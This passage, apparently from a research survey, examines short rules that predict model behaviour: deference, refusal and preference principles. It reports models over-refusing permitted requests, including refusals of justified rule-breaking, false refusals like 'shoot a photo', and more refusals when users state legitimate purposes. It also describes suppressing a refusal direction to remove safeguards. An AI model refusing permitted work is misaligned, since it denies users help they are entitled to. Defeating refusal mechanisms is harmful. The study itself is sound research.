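Ni reports Qwen's error rate for all 36 combinations, and in at least 98% of the errors under the original wording, Qwen chose the option that the note endorsed. These figures are enough to calculate the fidelity of any rule based on the four factors, by averaging its accuracy over the combinations.

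| Rule: Qwen follows the note if… | Original wording | New wording | New wording, less certain questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 61.0% | 66.9% | 42.0% |
| always | 39.0% | 33.1% | 58.0% |
| it contains an argument | 72.0% | 69.6% | 61.9% |
| it contains an argument and comes before the question | 73.6% | 73.8% | 57.4% |
| it contains an argument and comes from an authority | 74.0% | – | – |

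The best two-condition rule for the original wording is "follows the note if it contains an argument and comes from the organiser or a professor". The second condition adds only two points of fidelity and lowers the MCC from 0.45 to 0.44.

This rule leaves out the interactions with tone and position. It predicts that Qwen will follow a professor's hedged argument placed after the options, but Qwen did so only 30% of the time. It also predicts that Qwen will ignore a participant's assertive argument placed before the question, but Qwen followed such arguments 66% of the time. A longer rule gets both cases right. It predicts that Qwen will follow a note that contains an argument and meets at least two of three conditions: the speaker is an authority, the tone is assertive, and the note comes before the question. This is an m-of-n test like those in TREPAN's trees. It makes the best possible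 prediction for each of the 36 combinations, and its fidelity is 77.6%.

No rule built from these four factors can do better on these data. Ni had Qwen always pick its most probable next word, which removes nearly all randomness, so most of the remaining 22% must come from differences between the questions. A better rule would need predicates for the question itself, or for Qwen's confidence in the answer.

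The rules were drawn from the same figures used to score them on the original wording, so those scores are not held-out results. The other two columns are a partial test. Ni repeated the experiment with independently written prompts, all assertive, and published the results averaged over two speakers, so the rules about authority can't be scored there. The rule "contains an argument and comes before the question" kept its fidelity on questions that Qwen reliably answered correctly. On questions that Qwen had answered correctly in only three to five of the seven screening runs, the rule did slightly worse than the constant guess "always". Qwen would have made some errors on those questions even without a note. A full test would hold out whole questions, because each one appears in all 36 combinations.

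The rules are unlikely to apply to every model. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) gave models trivia questions with an added note saying that a "verified source" supported a wrong answer. The note reversed 45–88% of correct answers in seven of eight models but had no such effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a rule that the model never defers to such notes would fit Gemini better.

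### Sources and users inside the model

A rule such as "follows confident claims of expertise" doesn't distinguish between a verified source and a user who claims to be an expert. Kumar and Chopra tested whether models process the two in the same way. For each kind of endorsement, they calculated the average difference it makes to the model's activations, called a direction, and removed that direction while the model answered.

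| Model | Direction removed | Change in following a wrong source (points) | Change in following a wrong user (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | user | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | user | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | user | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In Qwen and GPT-OSS, removing each direction mainly affected the matching kind of deference. The separation was weaker in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced deference to users about as much as removing the user direction did. A single rule for both kinds of endorsement could therefore fit the outputs while merging processes that are partly separate. The internal method failed in Gemma-4, another open model. The direction it found showed whether an endorsement was present, but removing that direction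 barely changed how often the model followed a wrong source.

### Deference to past decisions

Advice can also take the form of precedent. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to decide 65 requests under written policies on matters such as refunds. Each was a close call that the model had approved in some of four trials and denied in others. Each prompt included three past cases that were near-copies of the request, and the researchers varied the facts and the recorded decisions separately. The table shows the share of requests that DeepSeek approved.

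| Recorded decision in past cases | Their facts support approval | Their facts support denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| Denied | 5.6% | 28.7% |

The approval rate was 42 points higher on average when the past cases were recorded as approved. It was lower when the facts of those cases supported approval, perhaps because the new request looked weaker beside stronger ones. The rule "approves if the past cases were approved" is right 71% of the time, compared with 62% for "always denies". The best two-condition rule is odd but right 74% of the time. Under it, DeepSeek approves if the past cases were approved even though their facts supported denial.

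Neither rule would generalise well. When the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect of the recorded decisions fell from 43 points to 9, so a rule based on them would be right only about 54% of the time.

### Handing a decision back to users

Deference is much easier to predict when the prompt states who should decide. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus to recommend one of five options to two people who had rated them all. In one example the ratings were:

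| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second person | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |

Option C has the highest total, 10, but leaves the first person with a rating of 1. Option D has the highest minimum, 4. The ratings alone don't determine which method is fairer.

Du used 1,000 sets of random ratings and 1,000 sets of real film ratings, each under three conditions. The prompt left open who should choose the method, gave that choice to the model, or reserved it for the users. The two methods gave different results in 1,200 of the 2,000 sets. In those sets, the models recommended an option 93–98% of the time when the prompt left open who should choose, and every time when it gave them the choice. When the prompt reserved the choice for the users, the models almost always explained the alternatives and asked which method to use.

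The other 800 sets show what else mattered when the users kept the choice.

| Ratings | Sets | GPT recommends | Claude recommends | Qwen recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both people have the same favourite | 400 | 100% | 98.5% | 82.8% |
| Favourites differ, methods agree | 400 | 1.0% | 65.3% | 20.3% |
| Methods disagree | 1,200 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

These figures support the rule that GPT hands the decision back if the users keep the choice of method and do not share a single favourite. When the users kept the choice, this rule correctly predicted GPT's behaviour in 1,995 of the 2,000 sets (99.8%), compared with 80% for the rule that GPT always hands the decision back. It misses the 7% of conflicts that GPT handed back when the prompt left open whether the users kept the choice.

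The same rule fits Qwen 92.5% of the time and Claude only 87%. Changing the second condition to "the two methods disagree" raises Claude's figure to 93%. Such short rules work so well partly because the prompt included an instruction to consult the users if different reasonable approaches could lead to different choices, so the rules mostly describe how each model interpreted that instruction.

Predicting which option a model recommends is harder. When the prompt left the method open and the two methods disagreed, GPT picked the option with the highest total in 95.5% of its recommendations for random ratings, but in 55.6% for film ratings. Repeating an identical prompt changed its choice in 8% of cases, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the drop.

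## When models refuse

Developers train models to decline certain requests, but it is often unclear whether a response counts as a refusal. Any rule about when models refuse therefore depends on how researchers define refusal.

### What counts as a refusal

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) classify responses as full compliance, partial compliance or non-compliance according to what each response delivers. A model therefore complies if it announces a refusal but then writes the requested text. Writing something else without announcing a refusal counts as non-compliance.

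Sixteen models received 200 harmful prompts from 14 categories. They complied fully with 17% of requests, complied partially with 4% and did not comply with 77%. A safety filter blocked most of the rest. Compliance ranged from 8% for Llama 3.1 8B to 38% for Qwen3-32B with reasoning, so a single rule would not fit all the models.

Many earlier studies detected refusals by searching for stock phrases. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) counted any response containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" as a refusal, and checked for harmful content with a second measure. Such lists go out of date. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while those released by early 2026 apologised in at most 4%. Across all 16 models, 10% of refusals contained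 no direct statement that the model would not do the task.

Language models can now label responses as refusals, though they also make mistakes. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.5, which agreed with human labels on 95 of 100 responses. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, even a rule that perfectly predicts a model's refusals will score only about 95%. How researchers treat partial refusals can matter more than these errors, as it did when Gondil asked models to predict their own refusals.

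Some evasive answers are harder to classify than plain refusals. *R1dacted* (2025) studied censorship in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, using 10,030 prompts that tend to trigger it. Some responses were plain refusals, and others were stock passages praising China that did not answer the question. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, a study of 14 models' responses about political figures, calls refusals "hard censorship" and the omission or downplaying of important facts "soft censorship". A rule fitted only to refusals would classify soft censorship as compliance.

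### Searching for forbidden topics

Most rule searches use properties that a researcher chose in advance, but refusal discovery gets candidates from the model. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) introduced a program that prompts a model to name sensitive topics, removes duplicates and tests each topic with six requests. If the model refuses at least three, the program adds the topic to a list and uses it as a starting point for further searching. Each entry amounts to a simple rule, "refuses requests about this topic".

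The researchers tested the program on Tulu 3 8B, an open model whose safety training data are public. From those data they had a list of 36 refused topics to check the results against, including fraud, violence, and requests to describe a dream or produce a format the model cannot handle. With 1,000 prompts, the program found 31 of the 36 according to the study's abstract, or 30 according to its results table. The researchers found 28 by just asking Tulu what it refuses, so the more elaborate search added only two or three topics.

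The search can find only topics that a model can put into words. Rager and colleagues point out that a model might systematically refuse a topic without having learned any general statement that the topic is forbidden. The answer key is also limited because it lists the topics the model was trained to refuse, and the model may not refuse all of them.

The search made a bigger difference on a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. It found refusals about Taiwan, Tibet, human rights and the Chinese political system, none of which had come up when asking the model directly. This version was built from Llama 3.3 70B, which did not refuse these topics, so the refusals probably came from the additional training.

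The company Perplexity released another variant, R1-1776, which it marketed as "decensored". Rager and colleagues found that a compressed copy, which stored each of the model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, none of which the uncompressed model refused. Perplexity had been serving the compressed copy to customers, and fixed the problem by April 2025. A refusal rule learned from one copy of a model may therefore fail on another copy that is supposed to behave identically.

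### What a topic list leaves out

Finding 31 of 36 topics measures recall, but not how well the list predicts individual refusals. A model that refuses half of all requests about a topic has a 66% chance of refusing at least three out of six. The rule "refuses requests about this topic" would be right only half the time for that model.

Li and colleagues' results also suggest that knowing a prompt's topic does little to help predict non-compliance when the prompts were chosen to be harmful. The models failed to comply with 95% of requests about violent crimes and 47% of requests for specialised advice, the lowest rate for any category. A rule that always predicts non-compliance is right 77% of the time. Adding an exception for specialised advice would improve accuracy by about 6 points within that category, or 0.6 points overall if the category made up a tenth of the prompts.

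Within a topic, whether a model refuses can depend on how the request is worded. *Refuse without Refusal* gives the example of "Where can I shoot a good photo?", which some models refuse because it resembles dangerous requests such as "How do I shoot someone?" The researchers split each refusal used in safety training into a stock statement and an explanation. Training on the explanations alone reduced false refusals without making the model less safe. One interpretation is that the stock statements teach a model to associate refusing with risky-sounding words, while the explanations direct it to what makes a request harmful.

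Stating the purpose of a request can make a model more likely to refuse it. Scale Labs, a research group at the company Scale AI, tested models on requests from people defending computer systems against attack. When the researchers removed phrases such as "I'm on the blue team", meaning the defenders, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, although they had expected such phrases to reduce refusals. Models refused most often when a claim of authorisation appeared alongside words associated with attacks.

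The authors suggest that models treat the justification as a sign of an attempted trick. A forum post, *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more*, reports a similar effect for some models on a harmless paraphrasing task. That experiment used only 100 items and four models, but together the two results make "states a legitimate purpose" a predicate worth testing, possibly as a reason for refusal.

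Whether a model refuses can also depend on which group a request targets. Khorramrouz and Levy, in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models refused to write harmful content about some groups more often than others, with differences by gender, sexual orientation, nationality and religion. A list of refused topics with a single entry for "hate speech" would hide these differences.

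### Getting around unfair restrictions

*Blind Refusal* varies the circumstances of a request more systematically. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked models to help users get around restrictions imposed by 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords and sports clubs. Some of the restrictions were justified and served as controls. For the others, the user had one of four kinds of reason to break them:

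- The authority is illegitimate, such as a military junta imposing a curfew.
- The restriction itself is unjust or absurd, such as a workplace ban on wearing red.
- Its application is unfair, such as fining one street vendor while ignoring dozens of others without permits.
- The restriction is sound but the situation justifies an exception, such as crossing private land because a flood has washed out the only path.

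Gemini 3 Pro wrote 1,290 requests covering 84 of the 95 combinations of reason and authority. Automated checks removed cases where the injustice was debatable or the user needed a forged document, which a model might refuse for other reasons. The researchers then sent the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families, including Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4.

GPT-5.4 labelled the responses. A response counted as help only if the user could act on it to get around the restriction. Responses that offered only sympathy, general information or advice to consult a lawyer counted as refusals, so the refusal rates are higher than they would be if only explicit refusals counted.

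| Restriction | Requests | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Justified (control) | 209 | 95.8% |
| Sound, but an exception is justified | 244 | 77.3% |
| Unjust or absurd | 337 | 76.4% |
| Unfairly applied | 372 | 76.2% |
| Imposed by an illegitimate authority | 128 | 67.1% |

Overall, models refused 75.4% of requests where the user had a good reason. They refused more than 60% of requests in most combinations of reason and authority. The kind of authority affected refusal rates most when the authority was illegitimate.

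Refusal depends more on whether helping would require knowledge that is dangerous in other settings, such as how to defeat an alarm. Among requests with a good reason, an automated check flagged 57% as requiring such knowledge. The table below gives the refusal rate for each combination.

| | Requires dangerous knowledge | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction is justified | 97.2% | 92.9% |
| User has a good reason to break it | 88.0% | 59.6% |

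The word "blind" fits these figures poorly. When a request required no dangerous knowledge, a good reason lowered the refusal rate by 33 percentage points. The models seem to respond to the justification for a restriction, although they still refuse most of the time.

Some of the remaining refusals may be due to the method the user asks for. In one case, a volunteer bringing water to refugees in a desert wants to disconnect a truck's GPS antenna without triggering a tamper alert. In another, a doctor wants to create shadow patient records to avoid reporting patients' immigration status. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the doctor, citing the risk of missed allergies and misdirected lab results. Testing the same method against both a justified and an unjustified restriction would show how much the method and the restriction each contribute to refusals.

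### Discussing the reason and refusing anyway

Pattison and colleagues also recorded whether a response seriously considered the reason for breaking the restriction. The models did this in 57.5% of cases where the user had a good reason, and in 56.5% of their refusals. These figures imply that models helped about 26% of the time when they considered the reason and 23% when they did not. The researchers conclude that refusing is decoupled from the ability to reason about whether a restriction is legitimate.

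The combined figures hide large differences between models. The same rates can be calculated for each model from the published breakdowns. Gemini 3.1 Pro helped in about 52% of cases where it considered the reason and 31% where it did not. GPT-5.4 without reasoning helped in about 7% of cases where it considered the reason and 14% where it did not. The researchers' conclusion fits GPT-5.4 much better than Gemini. Human reviewers also found that the automated judge credited models with considering the reason too often, so models probably did so in fewer than 57.5% of cases.

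Even for Gemini, this could not serve as a condition in a behavioural rule, because it describes the response rather than the request.

### A short rule for these refusals

No published study seems to derive a compact refusal rule from a language model's outputs and report its fidelity on held-out prompts. *Blind Refusal* gives figures detailed enough to test a few rules, but only on the cases used to choose them.

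For all 18 configurations together, the rule "always refuses" is right 78.7% of the time, and no rule based on the two conditions in the second table does better. Refusal is the more common outcome in all four cells, so changing the prediction for any cell would lower fidelity.

Individual models are more interesting. The table below compares three rules:

- **A:** always refuses.
- **B:** refuses unless the user has a good reason and helping requires no dangerous knowledge.
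- **C:** refuses only if helping requires dangerous knowledge.

| Model | Fidelity of A | Fidelity of B | Fidelity of C | MCC of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.9% | 77.5% | 72.6% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% | 71.9% | 66.6% | 0.38 |
| Grok 4 | 46.0% | 70.8% | 72.0% | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.4 without reasoning | 91.6% | 70.0% | 64.9% | 0.35 |

Rule B is the best of the three for Gemini and improves on the constant guess by more than 10 points. For Grok, rule C is slightly better, because Grok helped with 61% of the requests to evade justified restrictions when they required no dangerous knowledge. Adding whether the user had a good reason does not improve Grok's best short rule.

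Rule A, "always refuses", best predicts GPT-5.4's individual responses, but rule B is more useful for finding the conditions that affect refusals. Rule B has an MCC of 0.35 for this model. It picks out the requests that GPT-5.4 was most likely to help with, although the model refused 79% of those too.

Even Gemini refused 36% of the requests for which rule B predicts help. The researchers had every model pick its most probable next word, so randomness probably explains few of these refusals. The rule is more likely missing a predicate, possibly one describing the method the user wants to use.

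A proper test would need new requests, preferably involving authorities and methods missing from the original set, and a way to determine which predicates hold for each request. In *Blind Refusal*, the dataset's design determines whether the user has a good reason, and a language model labels whether an answer requires dangerous knowledge. To apply a rule to ordinary prompts, an executor would have to make both judgments.

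### One direction inside the model

White-box studies of refusal start from the model's activations rather than the circumstances of a request. Arditi and colleagues examined 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found a single direction in each model's activations that affected refusal. Suppressing it sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and strengthening it made the models refuse harmless ones.

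Google's Gemma 7B normally listed the benefits of yoga when asked. When the researchers strengthened the direction in the model's activations, it declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous without proper guidance. The change to the activations caused the refusal, so the model's stated reason was at best incomplete. A written rule about prompts could not have predicted this refusal, because the prompt had not changed.

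A single refusal direction does not imply that the model follows a single short rule. Suppose a model refuses whenever its activation along the direction, s, is above a threshold t. The rule "refuses if s > t" is compact and might predict refusals very well. But the model computes s from the prompt over many layers, and s may depend on the topic, wording, stated purpose and target in ways that have no short description.

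Predicting a refusal from s also requires white-box access, while a written rule needs only the prompt. Users can see from a written rule, but not from a value of s, what to change in a prompt, such as leaving out an unnecessary claim of authorisation.

### Several features behind a refusal

Later work suggests that refusal involves more than one direction inside the model. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* used sparse autoencoders to look for features that cause refusals in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the features were redundant and stayed inactive unless the researchers first suppressed others.

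Redundancy makes ablation results harder to interpret. If suppressing a feature leaves a refusal unchanged, the feature may be irrelevant, or another feature may have compensated for it. The same problem arises with prompts. If a model refuses whenever a request mentions a weapon or describes a threat, deleting the weapon from a prompt that contains both will not stop the refusal. A researcher who removed one property at a time could wrongly conclude that neither matters.

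The forum post *refusal is complicated as hell an update* goes further and describes refusal as a bundle of components. It reports separate directions for two categories of harm, but acknowledges that it cannot yet show the two have different causes. Two directions can differ geometrically and still have the same effect on behaviour. If the components turn out to be separate, one rule per category might describe a model better than a single rule for all refusals.

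Internal features can also suggest predicates that nobody thought to put in a rule. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* traced the refusal direction back to features in earlier layers. For a prompt about hugging, the researchers interpreted the most influential feature as "sexual content". A list of refused topics would probably not include hugging, and a person reading the prompt might not guess why the model refused it. The feature suggests the rule "refuses when a request about physical contact seems sexual", which anyone could test on new prompts about hugging, massage or dancing without access to the model's internals.

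## Principles inferred from preference judgments

A language model can also act as a judge, reading a prompt and two answers and picking the better one. Developers use these judgments, along with people's, to rank and train other models. Each judgment records which answer was preferred but not why.

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, introduced a way to compress such a record into a short list of written principles. The name refers to Constitutional AI, a training method from the company Anthropic in which a model judges answers by a written list of principles, the constitution. The inverse problem starts with the judgments and looks for the constitution c, of at most n principles, that maximises

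agreement(p₀, p_M(c)).

Here p₀ stands for the recorded preferences and p_M(c) for the preferences of a language model M with c in its prompt. Agreement is the share of pairs on which the two match. The algorithm has five steps.

1. A language model reads one pair of answers and the recorded preference, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". It does this for many pairs.
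2. A clustering program groups principles with similar meanings.
3. The algorithm keeps one random principle from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair and votes for the first answer, the second, or neither if the principle is irrelevant.
5. The algorithm drops principles that apply to under 10% of pairs or do not help to reproduce the preferences. It ranks the others by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top n.

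The later steps can remove a bad principle but not improve it. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (Henneking and Beger, 2025) found that many proposed principles were far too specific. For example, one required the judge to select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce.

### Whose principles they are

Principles inferred from preference judgments describe whoever made the judgments, and the method is the same whether the judge is a person or a language model. When the judge is a language model, the principles are behavioural rules for that model. AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, three data sets that recur in this research, record human preferences, so agreement with them does not measure how faithfully the principles describe a language model.

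Even when the preference data comes from humans, the score depends partly on the model that applies the principles, because that model already favours some responses without them. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o matched people's choices about as well without a constitution as with one. High agreement on such data therefore doesn't show that the principles contributed anything.

To get around this, Findeis and colleagues reversed all the labels, so that the constitution had to override GPT-4o's usual preferences. On 324 test pairs, GPT-4o matched 34% of the reversed labels without a constitution and 61% with one, so the principles clearly carried some information. But reversing GPT-4o's unaided picks would have matched about 66%, so the constitution did slightly worse than the one-line rule "prefers the answer that GPT-4o would reject".

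Henneking and Beger used a different control, a constitution of irrelevant principles such as preferring cats to dogs. On 500 pairs from a data set about harmless answers, the original algorithm's constitution reproduced 60.7% of the preferences and the irrelevant one reproduced 56.6%. With so few pairs, chance could explain much of that gap. The algorithm scored 92% on artificial data in which five known principles had shaped the preferred answers, compared with 62.5% for the irrelevant constitution.

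### Combining conflicting principles

A list of principles doesn't settle what to do when they conflict. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into three roles to show where such conflicts matter. The discoverer proposes principles. The annotator applies each principle to each pair of answers and votes for A, B or "not applicable". The executor turns the principles or the votes into a final choice.

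Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. Answer A is a short, correct paragraph. Answer B is a longer list of steps, one of which would damage the carpet. Three made-up principles apply:

| Select the response that… | Accuracy on training pairs | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| is factually correct | 70% | A |
| uses bullet points | 62% | B |
| gives more detailed steps | 60% | B |

A majority vote gives B by two to one, while a priority order gives A because it follows the most accurate principle that applies. A language model given the three sentences could choose either, and the list does not indicate which is right.

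Clifford and colleagues measured how often this matters on AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, with six language models including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini. Each constitution had 30 principles. They also evaluated a refined method, ICAI+, which tests candidate principles on up to 100 pairs, drops weak ones early and asks the discoverer to rewrite mediocre ones after showing it where they succeed and fail. The table gives averages on held-out pairs, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

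| Executor | Accuracy, original principles | Accuracy, refined principles | Agreement with language model judge, original | Agreement with language model judge, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority order | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Many small trees (LightGBM) | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
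| Single decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

With the original principles, the judge and the majority vote disagreed on more than a quarter of pairs. As with TREPAN's trees, we can work out from the averages how often the judge was right in the disagreements. It was right in about 57% of them when it used the original principles and 52% when it used the refined ones. After refinement, then, the judge was hardly better than chance at predicting people's preferences when it departed from a simple count. But it still departed often enough that predicting its choices by a majority vote over the refined principles would be wrong on more than a fifth of pairs.

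Refinement raised the judge's accuracy by only one point, well within the margin of error, but raised the majority vote's by four, partly because the original principles overfitted. The researchers chose the 30 principles that gave the majority vote its best accuracy on training pairs. On held-out pairs, that accuracy fell from 69.5% to 60.7% with the original principles and from 70.2% to 64.6% with the refined ones. A narrow principle, such as one preferring "more specific hashtags", applies to so few pairs that it can easily score well by luck.

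The refined principles are broader, and some leave much to the annotator's judgment. One favours "the most correct and complete essential information, unless excessive detail obscures accuracy", which is close to asking which answer is better. Refinement may therefore have moved some of the hidden judgment from the executor to the annotator, which is also a language model, instead of stating it in the principles.

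Single decision trees did worst with both sets of principles, and Clifford and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. If an odd number d of principles all vote, a tree that reproduces their majority can output A only after checking at least (d + 1)/2 votes for A, because otherwise the unchecked votes could all go to B and reverse the majority. At most (d − 1)/2 votes remain unchecked, so each leaf that outputs A covers at most 2^((d − 1)/2) patterns of votes. A wins in 2^(d − 1) patterns, so the tree needs at least 2^((d − 1)/2) leaves.

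With 29 principles, a decision tree needs 16,384 leaves to count their votes but only 59 to apply them in priority order. Small trees therefore tend to resemble priority orders even when counting would work better. TREPAN's m-of-n tests avoid this problem because one node can count several votes.

### Disagreement about what a principle means

The annotator's votes are unstable. Clifford and colleagues had all six models apply the same sample of principles. When two models both considered a principle relevant to a pair, they voted the same way 72% of the time for original principles and 73% for refined ones, so rewriting the principles barely improved agreement. A single model that repeated the task matched its earlier votes about 81% of the time.

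The paper emphasises the gap between 73% and 81%, which suggests that models interpret the same words differently. The 81% is at least as troubling, because the models always chose their most probable next word and so should have been nearly consistent. Each prompt asked about several principles at once, so the votes may have depended on which principles appeared together.

If each model has a usual vote on every pair and departs from it equally often on every pair, two models with identical usual votes would agree 81% of the time. Agreement of 72% would mean that their usual votes differ on about one pair in seven. By this rough estimate, most of the disagreement between models would come from inconsistency within each model.

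### Different lists with the same accuracy

Clifford and colleagues also compared two constitutions for the PRISM data, which come from conversations about values and controversial topics. DeepSeek V3.1 discovered and applied one, and GPT-4o mini the other. DeepSeek's constitution favours answers that express understanding of the user's concern, focus on relationships and fully embody a character's traits. GPT-4o mini's favours answers that invite the user to elaborate, give practical advice about cash flow and avoid mentioning previous recipe failures. DeepSeek's constitution reproduced 65.7% of held-out preferences, and GPT-4o mini's reproduced 66.0%.

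The researchers conclude that accuracy does not identify a unique explanation, a general problem when different rules fit equally well. Here, though, the similar accuracy may have more to do with the judges than with the lists. When a majority vote applied the principles, DeepSeek's list scored 65.2% and GPT-4o mini's scored 60.8%. With 400 test pairs, that gap is suggestive but not conclusive. Many of the principles also rarely applied. The median principle was relevant to about 2% of training pairs for DeepSeek and 7% for GPT-4o mini, so both judges must often have relied on their own preferences.

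People probably can't tell which of two lists of principles is better just by reading them. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), people rated principles from Inverse Constitutional AI and principles based on people's stated reasons and values. When they saw the principles one at a time, they had no significant preference for either kind, and their ratings differed significantly on only one of seven qualities.

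### Learning weights instead of prompting a judge

An executor can also learn how much each principle should count. *RLIE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has a language model propose up to ten rules and apply each one separately to a text. Each rule's vote is +1 for one label, −1 for the other or 0 if the rule doesn't apply. A logistic regression, like the one Freedman and Toni fitted to choices, combines the votes using a weight for each rule and a constant term for any general leaning towards one label. The method then shows the language model the examples with the largest errors, asks for new or revised rules and refits the weights.

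In the carpet example, if the principles' errors were independent, the best weight for a principle with accuracy a would be log(a / (1 − a)). That gives 0.85 in favour of A and 0.49 + 0.41 = 0.90 in favour of B, so B wins. If the first principle were 72% accurate instead of 70%, A would win. A majority vote and a priority order are both less sensitive to each principle's reliability.

Yang and colleagues tested four ways of using the finished rules on six tasks, such as detecting fake reviews and predicting which of two tweets would get more retweets. The table shows the average accuracy of each method across the tasks.

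| How the rules produce an answer | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic combiner | 73.5% | 71.4% | 69.7% |
| Model prompted with the rules | 70.8% | 69.2% | 67.1% |
| … with the rules and their weights | 68.6% | 68.8% | 65.5% |
| … with the rules, the weights and the combiner's answer | 71.7% | 69.1% | 68.5% |

Adding the weights to the prompt made all three models less accurate. Even when the prompt included the combiner's answer, the models overrode it often enough to do worse than the combiner alone. They could apply single rules well enough to be useful, but they were poor at adding up the evidence.

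By contrast, the language model judge used by Clifford and colleagues did at least as well as any formula, probably because the tasks differ. A model trained on human feedback has already learned roughly which answers people like, and it can use this when the principles are vague. It has learned much less about fake reviews. Without rules, DeepSeek identified them with only 54% accuracy, compared with 71% for the combiner.

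The weights can also show that a rule set is simpler than it looks. One run on predicting which headlines attract readers kept three rules, with weights of 0.039 for surprising outcomes, 0.005 for relatable scenarios and zero for urgency. Leaving aside the general leaning, the surprise rule always outweighs the relatability rule when both apply, so the combiner has in effect learned to apply two rules in order of priority.

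Yang and colleagues' labels are facts about the texts, such as whether a review is fake, so their results measure accuracy rather than fidelity. Replacing those labels with a model's verdicts would turn the method into a search for behavioural rules.

### Extracting rules from model judges

GloVE looks for a model's own rules. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling et al., 2025) applied it to Granite Guardian and Llama Guard, two small models that classify text as harmful or harmless.

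The method starts with the judge's individual verdicts, and a separate language model suggests reasons for and against each one. A program called LIME estimates which words influenced the judge, and another language model discards any reason that those words do not support. For example, when one judge wrongly classified a question about cutting the heads off fish as harmful, the explanation was "harmful because of cutting off heads, despite the culinary context". GloVE then groups similar reasons and replaces each group with a broader label, after checking that the original reasons imply that label.

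The final rules keep the "despite" part but, oddly, treat it as a requirement. A rule such as "harmful if the text requests a weapon, despite a video game context" applies only when the text contains both the main reason and at least one opposing consideration, so a request for a real weapon would need a different rule.

Gajcin and colleagues compared GloVE with GELPE, an older method that builds a decision tree from important words. GloVE matched both judges at least 95% of the time on HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests. These two data sets are less informative than the others because they consist of harmful requests, so the rule "always harmful" should do very well on them too.

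| Data set | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: GELPE | Llama Guard: GloVE | Llama Guard: GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 71% | 71% | 73% | 73% |
| OpenAI moderation | 83% | 71% | 57% | 68% |
| SafeRLHF | 84% | 56% | 70% | 61% |
| XSTest | 74% | 52% | 60% | 63% |

GloVE did clearly better than GELPE for Granite Guardian but not for Llama Guard. On the OpenAI moderation texts, the full method matched Llama Guard 57% of the time, while always guessing "harmless" would have matched it at least 73% of the time. This follows from the result for a simplified version of GloVE without the check on broader labels. That version matched Llama Guard on 73% of the texts but did not correctly predict a single "harmful" verdict, so all of its matches were "harmless" verdicts.

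The rules were also hard for people to use. Gajcin et al. gave each of 18 colleagues rules from either GloVE or GELPE and asked them to predict a judge's verdicts on ten XSTest prompts. Participants were right 60% of the time with GloVE's rules and 58% with GELPE's, a difference that was not statistically significant, though they rated GloVE's explanations as more useful.

### Finding features before naming them

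Inverse Constitutional AI and GloVE both rely on a language model to propose the right reasons for a preference. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) starts with the differences between answers instead. It converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder splits the result into 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A language model then names each feature based on examples, and a logistic regression estimates how each feature affects the preference, controlling for length.

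This sparse autoencoder takes only the text of the answers as input, not a model's activations, so it cannot show how a judge reaches a decision.

Across seven data sets, the features captured about two-thirds of the predictive power of a reward model, a neural network trained to predict preferences directly. For each of five data sets, Movva and colleagues also compared the ten leading features with ten principles from Inverse Constitutional AI. Of the 50 features, 43 significantly predicted preferences, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles tended to be broader and missed some large effects, such as that of refusing a request in Chatbot Arena, which lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points.

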